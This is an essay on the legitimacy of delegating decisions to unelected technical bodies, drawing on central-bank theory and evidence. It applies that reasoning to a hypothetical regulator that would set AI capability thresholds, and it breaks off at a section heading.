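# Principles for Legitimate Delegation of Power to Unelected Technical Bodies

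## What delegation is and why its legitimacy is disputed

Legislatures often give unelected experts the power to make binding decisions. This grant of power is called delegation, and the bodies that receive it are called technical bodies. For example, a central bank sets interest rates, a utility regulator limits what a water company may charge, and a competition authority blocks a merger. Their members hold their posts because of their expertise. Supporters value these bodies because their members can make unpopular decisions without fear of the next election, while critics object largely because voters cannot remove those members.

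The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made one such decision on September 16, 2026, when its rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise interest rates by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. President Trump had long demanded lower rates. Irwin's *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (2026) reports that he had threatened to halt trade with countries that run a surplus with the US if the Fed did not cut rates. After the increase, Trump called colleagues of the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, "hostile" and "partisan", according to Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026), but the increase stood. In October the committee voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged. One of the dissenters, Governor Lisa Cook, whom Trump had been trying to fire for more than a year, wanted to raise them again.

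Suppose a similar body had power over artificial intelligence. A company finishes training a new AI model. The body's members test it, conclude that it could help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon, and forbid the company to release it until it has safeguards that work. The president and the company's customers object. The members are in much the same position as Warsh's committee, but their decision rests on the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened and on a limit that somebody had to choose. This is a large difference, because the committee could point to a published inflation rate of 3.3%, well above its 2% target, and could change course at its next meeting six weeks later.

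### Agents and trustees

Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define delegation as a formal decision in public law that moves policy-making authority away from elected politicians, and from offices that elected politicians manage directly, to a body outside both. An ordinary department of a ministry therefore does not count, however expert its staff. They list four common motives. Politicians may want to make a promise believable, to get hold of technical knowledge, to save themselves the labor of writing detailed rules, or to avoid the blame for something unpopular. (Preambles to statutes tend not to mention the last one.)

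Most research on the subject borrows a model from economics in which the politicians are principals and the technical body is their agent. An agent follows instructions. Agents also have views and interests of their own, and the gap between what the principals wanted and what the agent delivers is the "agency loss". Principals can limit the loss beforehand, by granting narrow powers, or afterwards, by monitoring the agent and overruling it. Thatcher and Stone Sweet express what remains as a subtraction:

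*zone of discretion = powers granted to the body − controls available to constrain or annul its decisions*

Each added control reduces the body's discretion, and with it the benefit of delegating. How much control to keep depends on why legislators are delegating. If they are unsure what good rules in a new field look like, they have reason to keep strong controls so that they can correct the body as problems emerge. They have to grant more power and keep weaker controls if they want to tie their successors to low inflation.

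Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist, argued that this model stops fitting once politicians have handed over a power more or less completely and for good. He preferred to call the recipient a trustee, "an agent and something more". The term comes from trust law, in which a settlor writes the rules of a trust and a trustee administers it for beneficiaries, as Rasmusen (1998) describes in *A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts*. For a central bank, the legislature would be the settlor and the public the beneficiary. Rasmusen thinks that "trustee" describes central bankers and judges better than "agent" does, and that pride, position and influence over policy often motivate them more than money. Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, went further and wanted this fiduciary principle to be central to how such bodies are run.

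The difference between an agent and a trustee matters when the grantor changes its mind. An agent adjusts, but a trustee can keep using the power against the grantor's later wishes, as long as it stays within the legal terms of the grant. The same institution can be both. The European Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the founding treaty, because its rulings bind the governments that signed it. It is closer to an agent when it interprets an ordinary EU regulation, because EU legislators can correct the ruling with a new law. Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that exactly where an agent becomes a trustee is an unsolved problem.

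Even a trustee remains subject to the legislature. Paul Tucker, who spent some thirty years at the Bank of England, wrote in a 2020 article for the Cato Institute that the legislature can rewrite or withdraw the mandate it gave a central bank, which is the legal statement of what the bank must achieve and which powers it may use. Congress could therefore change the Fed's instructions, but it would have to pass a statute to do so, and an angry remark from the president would not change them.

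### Degrees of insulation and of independence

Insulation is a body's legal protection from day-to-day political control. *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018), a lecture on the book of the same name, divides it into the body's control over its policy tools, job security for the people who use them, and a budget that does not depend on a yearly vote.

American agencies have these protections to very different degrees. In Tucker's 2018 classification, the Environmental Protection Agency was an executive agency, over which the president had daily leverage. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, was only semi-independent, because Congress voted on its budget every year. The Fed had all the protections, and Tucker reserves the term "independent agency" for bodies like it. He complains that an agency's insulation usually reflects who had bargaining power when Congress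 created it, and seldom any principle. Protections can also change after an agency is created. Trump's attempt to fire Cook has put the job security of the Fed's governors in doubt.

Insulation concerns who may interfere with a body. To describe how much the body may decide, economists distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means to an aim that someone else has set. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* describes the standard arrangement for central banks as instrument independence alone, in which the law fixes the goal and the bank picks the interest rate. The division is a little less clear in practice. Congress gave the Fed the goals of stable prices and maximum employment without ranking them, and the Fed itself decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

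Instrument independence for AI would mean that elected politicians decide how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear, and experts work out which models exceed that level. If the experts also chose the level, they would have goal independence, a much larger power.

### Legitimacy and public acceptance

Legitimacy gives people who disagree with a decision a reason to accept the body's right to make it. A homebuyer facing a more expensive mortgage after September's rate increase may think the Fed got it wrong and still think the decision was the Fed's to make. Polls can measure public acceptance, which is whether people actually accept that right.

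A body can have either without the other. The public may put up with an agency simply because hardly anyone has heard of it. Equally, a body with a decent claim to its power may be widely disliked. In 2009 Representative Ron Paul signed up 320 co-sponsors for a bill to audit the Fed. Yet government auditors had been examining the Fed's basic processes since 1978, as Philip Wallach notes in a review of Tucker's book for The American Interest. (In fairness to Paul, the Fed was at the time refusing to name the firms it had rescued.)

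Defenders of a technical body's legitimacy cite consent through elections, good results or fair procedure. Political scientists call these input, output and throughput legitimacy.

Voters consent indirectly, by electing a legislature that passes a statute fixing what an official may decide. A technical body also gets its authority from an elected legislature, but voters are far removed from it. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that voters lack the power to remove such a body. Citizens can be furious with an elected government without turning against the system of government, because they can vote that government out. They cannot vote out a central bank, so anger at its failures is liable to erode trust in the whole system.

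Experts naturally defend their power by pointing to good results, but this defense fails when the results are bad, which is when they most need one. Wallach's example is the international bank standards that regulators completed in Basel in 2004. These standards let banks calculate their own capital requirements from internal risk models, subject to some minimums, which encouraged banks to underestimate their risks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel regulators repeatedly said that cutting-edge expertise had produced the best possible rules, a claim that sounded self-serving after the crisis.

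Fair procedure includes general and predictable rules, openness, due process for the people affected, and courts that keep the body within the law. Tucker wants all of this but denies that it is enough, because judges cannot give a body the democratic authority it lacks. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, is more hopeful. He would keep regulators independent and build stronger accountability around them, whereas Tucker thinks that technocracy "should retreat a bit". They disagree largely about how much of the missing consent good procedure can replace.

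Some critics would reject both remedies. Wallach discusses the historian Quinn Slobodian, whose book *Globalists* (2018) traces how a circle of twentieth-century economists helped design international institutions that would protect markets from democratic majorities. If insulation serves that purpose, better procedure would not satisfy these critics, because they object to the insulation itself.

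### Tucker's checklist

The best-developed account of when such delegation is acceptable is Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018). It runs to more than 600 pages, but the principles themselves fill only four, which Money and Banking reprints. Tucker would allow a legislature to delegate to a fully insulated body only after wide public debate, and only if the case meets seven criteria:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
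2. What the public wants is fairly settled, and the problem is one that costs society a great deal.
3. There is a commitment problem, meaning that a government gains by promising a policy and later gains by breaking the promise, so that nobody believes it.
4. There is good reason to expect the policy tools to work, and a community of experts exists outside the body.
5. The body will not have to make big choices about who wins and who loses, or about society's values, and will not materially shift political power.
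6. The legislature has committees able to oversee how the body does its job and, separately, whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can confer the kind of esteem that makes members want to stick to the goal.

Five design precepts then cover how to delegate:

1. **Purposes and powers.** Legislators state the body's purpose, objectives, powers and limits. Outsiders must be able to monitor the objective, and if there are several objectives, they come in strict order of priority.
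2. **Procedures.** The law lays down who decides and how. Tucker favors a committee with equal votes, long and staggered terms, and appointments that no single politician controls.
3. **Operating principles.** The body publishes how it plans to use its discretion.
4. **Transparency and accountability.** The body discloses enough for elected representatives to judge both its conduct and the design of the regime.
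5. **Emergencies.** The law settles in advance what happens when a disaster pushes the body to the edge of its powers.

Tucker also sets constraints on giving one body several missions and asks its members not to comment on matters outside their remit. The lecture reduces the seven criteria to settled public preferences, a commitment problem, and the absence of big distributional or value choices, so these presumably matter most.

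Under this scheme, politicians can delegate too little as well as too much. Tucker sees a legitimacy problem that no redesign will fix if a body could never satisfy the principles. But the public misses out on better policy when politicians keep a decision that they could delegate in line with those principles.

Readers differ on how strictly to apply Tucker's seven criteria. Money and Banking reports that Tucker regards them as necessary and sufficient. Wallach, in The American Interest, calls them "demanding and perhaps rarely satisfied" and treats them as a guide to best practice, since legislatures will keep delegating regardless of what theorists think. Tucker's own "only if" favors the strict reading, but that reading is hard to follow in practice. Money and Banking finds that the Fed's practice falls short of the criteria in several places and still supports its independence.

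Other people dispute the substance. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that central bank independence in its current form might no longer be justifiable. He argued that the main problem had become too little inflation, but inflation has since risen, which weakens that reason. He also argued that central banks had moved closer to political matters such as the allocation of credit, and higher inflation does not answer that objection. Tucker relies on politicians to oversee technical bodies patiently. Wallach doubts they will, because their behavior after 2008 looked to him more like revenge.

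A central banker wrote this list, with stable money as the model case. Controlling AI models would be a very different task from keeping money stable.

### What a capability line is

A capability line is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which safeguards, delay or a halt become mandatory. For biological weapons, the line might be the point where a model can guide someone with no laboratory training through making a weapon they could not have made otherwise.

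Somebody has to decide where that point is, because help comes in degrees. One model might only repeat what is in textbooks, while a better one can work out why an experiment failed and what to change. Researchers can measure the difference, for instance by giving some novices the model and others only a search engine, and comparing how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in task. But if 5% finish a difficult step with the search engine and 15% with the model, the result doesn't establish whether the model helps too much. A strict limit may hold back a model that vaccine researchers would find useful, while a loose one leaves more people exposed to an attack. Weighing these risks and benefits requires a value judgment as well as evidence.

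The companies that build the most capable models now mostly draw these lines themselves, in safety policies that they write and can revise. This is not delegation by Thatcher and Stone Sweet's definition, because no public act transferred the decision to them. A legislature that wanted to take over the decision could draw the lines in statute, leave them to a minister, or create a technical body to draw them.

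## Checking that there is a reason to insulate the decision

As Money and Banking explains, Tucker denies that a need for expertise is enough to justify an independent agency, because ministers can hire experts to advise them. For example, a minister who must decide whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release can have experts test it and recommend an answer. If the minister lacks only knowledge, the experts' advice is enough, and voters can still remove the minister for a wrong decision.

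Legislatures can decide many technical questions with the help of advisers. Tax law is about as technical as policy gets, yet, as Majone points out, elected politicians write it in great detail. Legislators can also avoid the work of agreeing on details by leaving them to an ordinary department, without insulating the decision. Anyone who wants to insulate a decision therefore has to show that elected politicians would decide less well than the technical body, even if they had the same advice.

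Majone thinks the main reason to insulate a decision today is credibility. Elected politicians have little incentive to start policies that will succeed only after the next election, and no legislature can bind the one that follows it. People who know this have less trust in a government's promises, which can be harmful.

### Why a government breaks a good promise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain on which, ideally, nobody would build. Suppose the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. People expect the government to protect the plain anyway once enough houses stand on it, so they build, and the army's engineers later construct the levees. The government makes a sensible decision at each stage, but the result is houses in a bad place and a large bill for protecting them. A law against building on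 the plain would have prevented both.

Kydland and Prescott's general result covers any policy that a government chooses afresh at each date, picking whatever is best given what has already happened. People make decisions based on what they expect the government to do later, but the government has no reason to count this effect when it chooses, because those decisions have already been made. The result assumes that everyone agrees on the goal, that the government knows how its tools work, and that it considers the whole future. Neither ignorance nor short-sightedness causes the problem, so better advice does not solve it.

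Public utilities have the same problem. A water company cannot move its pipes once it has laid them, so politicians can please households by forcing the price of water below its full cost. A company that expects this will lay too few pipes. Majone cites historical research suggesting that American cities had this problem in the nineteenth century, and that nearly thirty states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 to remove the temptation for city politicians.

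### The inflation model

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the problem to a short formula. With simple numbers in place of their letters, society's loss is

*loss = ½π² − 4(π − πᵉ)*

where π is inflation in percent and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of a surprise. If prices rise more than people expected, firms hire more workers and the government's debts shrink in real terms. (The US public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so one point of surprise inflation wiped out about $10 billion of it.) A negative loss is a gain. The government in this model wants exactly what the public wants.

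Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, the loss is 0. But with expectations fixed at zero, each further point of inflation adds 4 units of benefit, while the added harm starts small and reaches 4 units at 4% inflation. The government therefore does best at 4%, where the loss is ½ × 16 − 4 × 4 = −8.

The public can do this calculation too, so it expects 4%. There is then no surprise to benefit from, and the loss is 8.

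The government cannot solve this problem by delivering zero inflation. If people expect 4% inflation and get none, employers have already agreed to wages that assumed rising prices, so they cut jobs and the loss is 16.

| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Government delivers 4% | −8 | 8 |

The government does better by 8 if it chooses 4%, whatever the public expects. Everyone therefore ends up with a loss of 8, although a promise people could rely on would have reduced it to 0.

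A government that cares about its reputation can do somewhat better. In Barro and Gordon's version, people who catch the government breaking a promise expect the worst for one period and then trust it again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 8 now and loses it 8 in the next period. Governments value the present more than the future, so they break it. They can keep a promise of slightly higher inflation. With these numbers, a government that values the next period at 90% of the present one can credibly promise inflation of about 0.2%, while one that values it at only half can credibly promise no less than about 1.3%. A government facing an election is probably closer to the second case.

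### Appointing someone who dislikes inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker gives the harm from inflation twice the weight society does, the banker stops at 2% inflation, the public expects 2%, and society's loss falls from 8 to 2. With four times the weight, the banker stops at 1% and the loss falls to 0.5.

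The formula leaves out shocks, so it implies that the best banker is the one who cares most about inflation. When the price of oil jumps, a banker who cares only about inflation will let unemployment rise as far as necessary to hold prices down. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

Legislators who appoint such a banker will regularly regret it, because once workers and lenders expect low inflation, a little extra inflation looks attractive again. Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (1986) predicts that Congress will complain about high interest rates but still reappoint the banker, because the appointment keeps next year's expected inflation low. The arrangement need not be permanent to help, as long as reversing it takes time, because surprise inflation has only short-term effects.

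Rogoff considered the objection that a central bank is "a mere veil" and that the government would overrule it as soon as their interests really diverged. He replied that surprise inflation moves wealth from lenders to borrowers, so some legislators will always have a reason to stall an attempt to overrule the bank.

He also considered writing the policy into the constitution. A rule prevents a government from giving in to temptation, but its drafters cannot foresee everything. In 1960, for example, economists knew much less about how to respond to an oil shock than they did by 1986. If the drafters add a vague exception for emergencies, a later government can abuse it.

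Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* later proposed changing the banker's instructions instead of the banker's preferences, and showed that a suitably low target removes the extra inflation. In the example, an ordinary banker told to aim for −4% overshoots by 4 points, so inflation is zero. Because this banker still responds normally to shocks, Svensson's method does better than Rogoff's, at least where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next.

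### Which tasks suit officials

A commitment problem alone is not enough to justify insulating a decision. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) observes that taxation and public spending are full of such problems, yet societies almost never hand these decisions to independent officials.

One account compares what politicians and officials are trying to achieve. In this account, a politician needs to satisfy voters just enough to win the next election and gains nothing from effort beyond that. An official wants to impress professional peers and future employers with their ability, so a better result always helps.

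Results depend on ability, effort and luck. When a task is so hard that candidates differ greatly in ability, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so unelected officials work harder to produce one. A politician in the same job has less reason to try, because the outcome depends mostly on talent and extra effort barely changes the odds of reelection. In one numerical case of the model, when the variance of ability rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of luck stays at 1, the official's marginal reward for effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the politician's falls from 0.28 to 0.18.

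Officials are therefore suited to difficult technical tasks even if they are no more gifted than politicians. Hard-to-measure results discourage both groups and do not by themselves favor either. But officials have an advantage if their peers can judge work that voters cannot.

Alesina and Tabellini find, however, that politicians would refuse to delegate policies that divide up money even when voters would prefer delegation. In their example, three voters share a cake. A politician needs only two of their votes, so gives those two voters half each and can get away with less work. An official who follows instructions to be fair gives everyone a third. Voters who did not yet know their share would prefer the official. Politicians would still refuse to delegate because deciding who gets what helps them win elections. A legislature's decision to keep a power is therefore weak evidence that it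 should.

A companion paper adds that politicians do better where flexibility is valuable and commitment problems are unlikely, or where a good policy has to fit with other policies and compensate the losers. Officials do better where small, powerful interests have a large stake in the decision.

Majone draws a simpler distinction, between delegating for efficiency and delegating for credibility. A legislature that delegates for efficiency wants its own wishes carried out faster or with more knowledge. One that delegates for credibility should, in theory, impose weaker controls. Franchino (2002) tested this on 601 provisions of European Union law that gave powers to the European Commission. Tight legal constraints were generally more common in delegation for credibility than in delegation for efficiency, roughly the reverse of what the theory suggests. Legislatures may be reluctant to give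 up control even when they have good reasons to do so.

How much counts as a commitment problem also needs settling. The philosopher Jens van 't Klooster, reviewing Tucker's book, notes that Tucker includes cases in which a government is merely likely to change its mind about the public interest. Taken at face value, this would let almost any policy qualify, and changing the government's mind is a large part of what elections are for. A stricter test has two parts. People must act on the promise before the government has to keep it, and the government must then gain by breaking it. Stable prices and water pipes both pass. (Van 't Klooster also doubts that a commitment problem is the only good reason to create an independent agency, and Alesina and Tabellini's criteria give some support to that doubt.)

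### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence comes from Alesina and Summers, who in 1993 compared 16 industrial countries over the years 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so the lower inflation seemed to come with little or no loss of output or jobs.

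The comparison covers only sixteen countries, though. A more basic problem is that a public that hates inflation, such as Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, may well demand both an independent central bank and low inflation. In that case, the bank's legal status explains little. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (González-Páramo, 2024) lists society's aversion to inflation among the reasons that independent central banks emerged.

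Newer studies follow many countries over time, which lets researchers compare a country with itself before and after a change in the law. They also measure independence in more detail. Davide Romelli's index, for example, scores central bank law from 0 to 1 on each of 42 features, including how long the governor serves and whether the bank may lend to the government. Garriga and Rodríguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave central banks more independence. González-Páramo concludes from this and similar work that independence lowers inflation significantly in rich and poor countries, even in autocracies. The effect shrank in the late 2010s, when inflation was very low almost everywhere. He finds no significant connection between independence and unstable output.

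These studies answer the objection only in part. Governments often reform the central bank in the same years as they cut deficits or open up trade, so the effects are hard to separate. Legal independence can also differ from independence in practice, as in Turkey, where President Erdoğan dismissed one governor after another.

The evidence for independent central banks is fairly good, and much better than for any other technical body. It gives weaker support to the theory behind them. Inflation might fall because the public believes the bank's promises, as Kydland and Prescott would expect, or because central bankers know more and dislike inflation more than politicians do. The results are useful evidence about promises in other fields only if the first explanation is right.

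### Promises to halt AI development

A promise to stop at a capability threshold is easy to keep while models are far below it. By the time a model crosses the threshold, its developer has spent heavily on training and customers are waiting, so stopping is expensive. Companies that set their own thresholds have already revised some of them in ways that made stopping less expensive.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

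Anthropic sets out its lines in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under its stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could be less safe.

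Both companies published their changes, and they had written the original policies before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers, so it would be hasty to call all the changes cheating. Some will have been improvements. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company moved a line because it learned the line was in the wrong place or because it found the line inconvenient, and the company may not be sure either.

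If a legislature took over the lines, the government would have to promise to enforce them, and would itself be tempted to break that promise. A law might forbid the release of any model that crosses a line for biological weapons unless the developer has effective safeguards. Safeguards take time and money to develop, so developers must start before they know whether they will need them. If they expect the government to relent when a valuable model is ready, they will put off the work. The model then crosses the line without safeguards, and the government has to choose between relaxing the rule and holding back a product on which jobs, tax revenue and perhaps military plans depend. This is the same position as that of the government with houses on its flood plain, and it meets both parts of the stricter test.

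The case for giving this decision to officials is mixed under Alesina and Tabellini's criteria. A handful of very rich companies have a large stake in the decision, and the work requires rare skills, both of which favor officials. But AI changes quickly, so flexibility is valuable, and halting a model affects defense, trade and employment, which politicians are better placed to balance.

Binding companies is also different from insulating whoever binds them. OpenAI and Anthropic both worried about less careful competitors. A law that applied to every developer in the country would remove much of that worry at home, and an ordinary department could enforce it. Insulation addresses the further danger that the government itself will give in to pressure.

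### Why a rival state changes the argument

Surprise inflation brings no lasting gain, because the benefit depends on people expecting less inflation than they get and disappears once their expectations adjust. But relaxing a capability line may bring a real advantage. If one country releases a more capable model, its companies can win customers and its army may get better tools, even if everyone expected the decision.

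The inflation formula needs only a small change to show the consequences. Let *x* be how far the home country relaxes its line and *y* how far a rival does:

*loss = ½x² − 4(x − y)*

The first term now stands for the danger from the home country's own models, and the second for its lead over the rival. The numbers are the same as before. If both countries hold their lines, each has a loss of 0. Each is better off relaxing to 4 whatever the other does, but if both relax, each has a loss of 8.

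An inflation-averse central banker changes what the public expects, so a country that commits to zero inflation cuts its loss from 8 to 0. Suppose the home country appoints a body that will never relax the AI line. That doesn't change what the rival wants, so the rival still relaxes to 4. On these numbers, insulating the decision raises the home country's loss from 8 to 16.

The result depends on how dangerous the models are. If the first term were forty times as large, the home country would relax by only a tenth of a unit, even if it had made no promise and its rival relaxed fully. Strict safeguards would then be in its own interest, and politicians who understood the danger would have little temptation to drop them. The commitment argument therefore gives weaker support for insulation to people who think a line protects against a catastrophe at home. They may still want an insulated body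 because they expect politicians to underestimate the danger, but that claim about politicians' judgment needs separate evidence.

Independent institutions often claim to see further ahead than elected governments. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article about the European Union, argues that volatility and government by emergency have made this claim look outdated. A rival's sudden lead in AI could easily create such an emergency, with strong pressure to suspend existing limits.

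Two countries could agree to hold their lines together, which would give each a loss of 0 in the example, but each would have to trust the other's enforcement. Majone describes the same difficulty with pollution. If governments agree to impose heavy fines on polluters and each polices its own factories, each is tempted to be lenient with domestic firms. A government that lacks credibility can make up for it by using force at home, but not abroad. European states dealt with this partly by giving powers to the European Commission, whose ability to monitor is limited but better than agreements between governments usually provide.

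No comparable body has authority over the countries that lead in AI. Insulated national bodies could help a little, since a foreign government has more reason to believe a test result if the home government had no power to change it.

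## Checking that the public agrees on the goal

A government should not commit its successors to a policy that half the public opposes. Tucker therefore asks for consensus among the parties and the public before a legislature insulates a body from political control. In The Regulatory Review, he writes that nobody seriously campaigns for high and unstable inflation, but the public is divided over environmental policy. By this standard, a legislature may give an insulated body the goal of low inflation, but should itself decide how strictly to protect the environment.

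Suppose a party wins an election with 52% of the vote and creates an insulated environmental agency, with strict targets, fourteen-year terms for its members and its own funding. Four years later, the other party wins with 52%. If the first government had left the decision to a minister, the new minister could relax the targets. But because the agency is insulated, it keeps enforcing them, and the voters who have just won get the policy they voted against. The new majority can try to repeal the law, but Tucker notes that US laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal.

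Delegating to an agency does not always lock in a political victory. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect borrowers, and gave it a single director and a budget that came from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly vote. Money and Banking describes sharp changes at the bureau after the 2016 election, when President Trump's budget director took over as acting head. The parties continued their old argument, now over who ran the bureau. Wallach, in the review of Tucker's book, thinks that handing an unresolved dispute to an agency only moves the dispute and damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations.

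Public disagreement about the goal also makes a promise to keep a rule less believable. A company that expects the next government to undo the rule has little reason to prepare for it, so insulating a technical body from politics may not solve the commitment problem if the public disagrees about the body's goal.

### A test with four parts

Tucker's criterion asks that society's preferences be "reasonably stable", which leaves plenty of room for argument. A legislature can make it more exact by checking four things:

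1. Most supporters of each main party want the goal.
2. The goal has survived at least one change of government.
3. People accept the price as well as the goal.
4. Support holds up when people hear the case against it.

A party that has just taken office has the power to drop the goal and often a motive to do so. If it keeps the goal, that is better evidence of agreement than anything it said while out of power.

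The price matters because nearly everyone supports a goal that costs nothing. Most drivers want cleaner air, but fewer would pay an extra $1,000 for a car to get it. An agency told to clean up the air has to settle on some price, and if the public hasn't agreed on one, the agency chooses it for them.

Opponents will eventually make their case, probably just after the body's first unpopular decision. If public support for the goal disappears then, the public had never firmly agreed on it.

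### How low inflation does on the test

People in many countries dislike inflation, and they dislike it more than economists do. For *Why Do People Dislike Inflation?* (1997), the economist Robert Shiller asked people whether they agreed that preventing high inflation was as important a national priority as preventing drug abuse or a decline in school quality. Among the American public, 52% fully agreed, compared with 18% of economists. Part of the gap comes from a belief that inflation makes people poorer. Economists point out that wages tend to rise too, so some of the public's agreement may rest on a mistake.

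Raising interest rates to lower inflation makes mortgages more expensive and can put people out of work. Since 1999, the Bank of England has regularly asked the British public whether they would rather see interest rates rise to keep inflation down, or keep rates down and let prices rise faster. Higher interest rates have usually been the more popular answer.

People would not accept unlimited unemployment to get low inflation. Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald, in *Preferences over Inflation and Unemployment* (2001), used surveys of life satisfaction among about a quarter of a million Europeans. One extra percentage point of unemployment lowered satisfaction as much as 1.7 extra points of inflation. On those figures, a central bank that cut inflation and raised unemployment by one point each would leave people less satisfied for as long as both changes lasted.

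One sign of public agreement is that the goal has survived several changes of government. In Britain, a Conservative government adopted an inflation target in 1992. Labour kept the target after winning the 1997 election, and within days gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The Conservatives opposed that change at first, but accepted it in 2000 and kept it when they returned to power in 2010.

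Tucker sets out two explanations of when governments grant central banks independence, and the second may explain why a party of the left freed the central bank. In the standard explanation, conservative parties serve the financial industry, which dislikes inflation, so the right should be the side that grants independence. In the other, the right benefits when voters expect the left to mismanage inflation, so the left has more reason to free the bank and remove that advantage. Tucker adds that independence lasts only if it brings general benefits, such as lenders no longer charging a government extra to cover the risk of inflation.

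New Zealand shows that parties can agree on a goal while disagreeing about what to give up for it. Its central bank had pursued stable prices under a 1989 law. A Labour-led government added employment to the bank's objectives in 2018 and a National-led one removed it in 2023, but both kept the goal of stable prices.

By this test, the public broadly agrees on low inflation as a goal, though agreement is weakest on how much to give up for it. Support for the goal also held when it required more sacrifice. Central banks raised interest rates steeply after inflation returned in 2021, yet the large rich democracies kept their inflation targets. Even Trump, who wants lower interest rates, promised voters lower prices.

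### Whether agreement has to come first

Waiting for full agreement might have kept Britain from ever creating an independent central bank, if the Conservatives accepted one only after living with it. Institutions may also shape how much people dislike inflation. Bernd Hayo, an economist who studied European attitudes in the 1990s, found that people in countries with low inflation reacted more strongly when prices rose. Germans may hate inflation partly because they had decades of stable prices under a strict central bank.

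The four-part test can allow for some of this if it applies to the goal and not to the body. Before 1997, British politicians largely agreed on low inflation but disagreed about who should set interest rates. Agreement about the body could reasonably come later. Tucker borrows an idea from the eighteenth-century political thinker Edmund Burke, that an institution can gain legitimacy by standing the test of time. But legislators should be careful with this argument, since supporters of any unpopular agency can say that the public will eventually accept it.

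A more serious objection is that waiting may be dangerous. Many countries agreed on low inflation only after suffering high inflation, which was painful but reversible. If people agree to control dangerous AI models only after someone has used one to kill thousands, the agreement will have come too late for the victims.

This is a good reason to act early, but a weaker reason to insulate the decision. A legislature with a narrow majority can require safeguards at once and have an ordinary department enforce them. The next government might repeal the law, but it might also take over an insulated body that has narrow support, as happened to the consumer bureau after 2016. Insulation delays a reversal somewhat, but it also takes away voters' control over a question on which they still disagree. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon the harm is likely to occur and how badly an ordinary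 department would do the job.

### What Americans want from AI policy

Polls on AI measure at least three things that are easy to confuse: whether people want to prevent a catastrophe, whether they want more regulation, and whether they would give up benefits or wait longer for new models. Only the last helps decide where a capability line should be. Nearly everyone would stop a model certain to cause mass deaths, but people are more likely to disagree about one that slightly raises the risk and also speeds up medical research.

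Fear of catastrophe is widespread. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll published in September, found that 73% of people were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% favored independent safety standards for AI companies. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which surveyed 2,140 adults the same month, found that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the two parties' supporters.

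Support for regulation is nearly as broad. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% want more and 12% want less. Support was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. Navigator is a progressive group, but an academic survey found much the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

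However, people can mean many things by "more regulation." In the AP-NORC survey, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want AI kept under human control. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose greatest worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Theusch might well tell a pollster that he wants stricter rules for AI, but a body that stopped models from helping with biological weapons would do nothing to protect his job.

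In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue that an AI regulator would threaten its own legitimacy if it measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality, because the public would distrust it. One reply is that no single body has to deal with everything, just as a central bank does not set the minimum wage. But legislators would then have to tell voters plainly that the body has a narrow task, and check that voters still support it.

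### What people would give up

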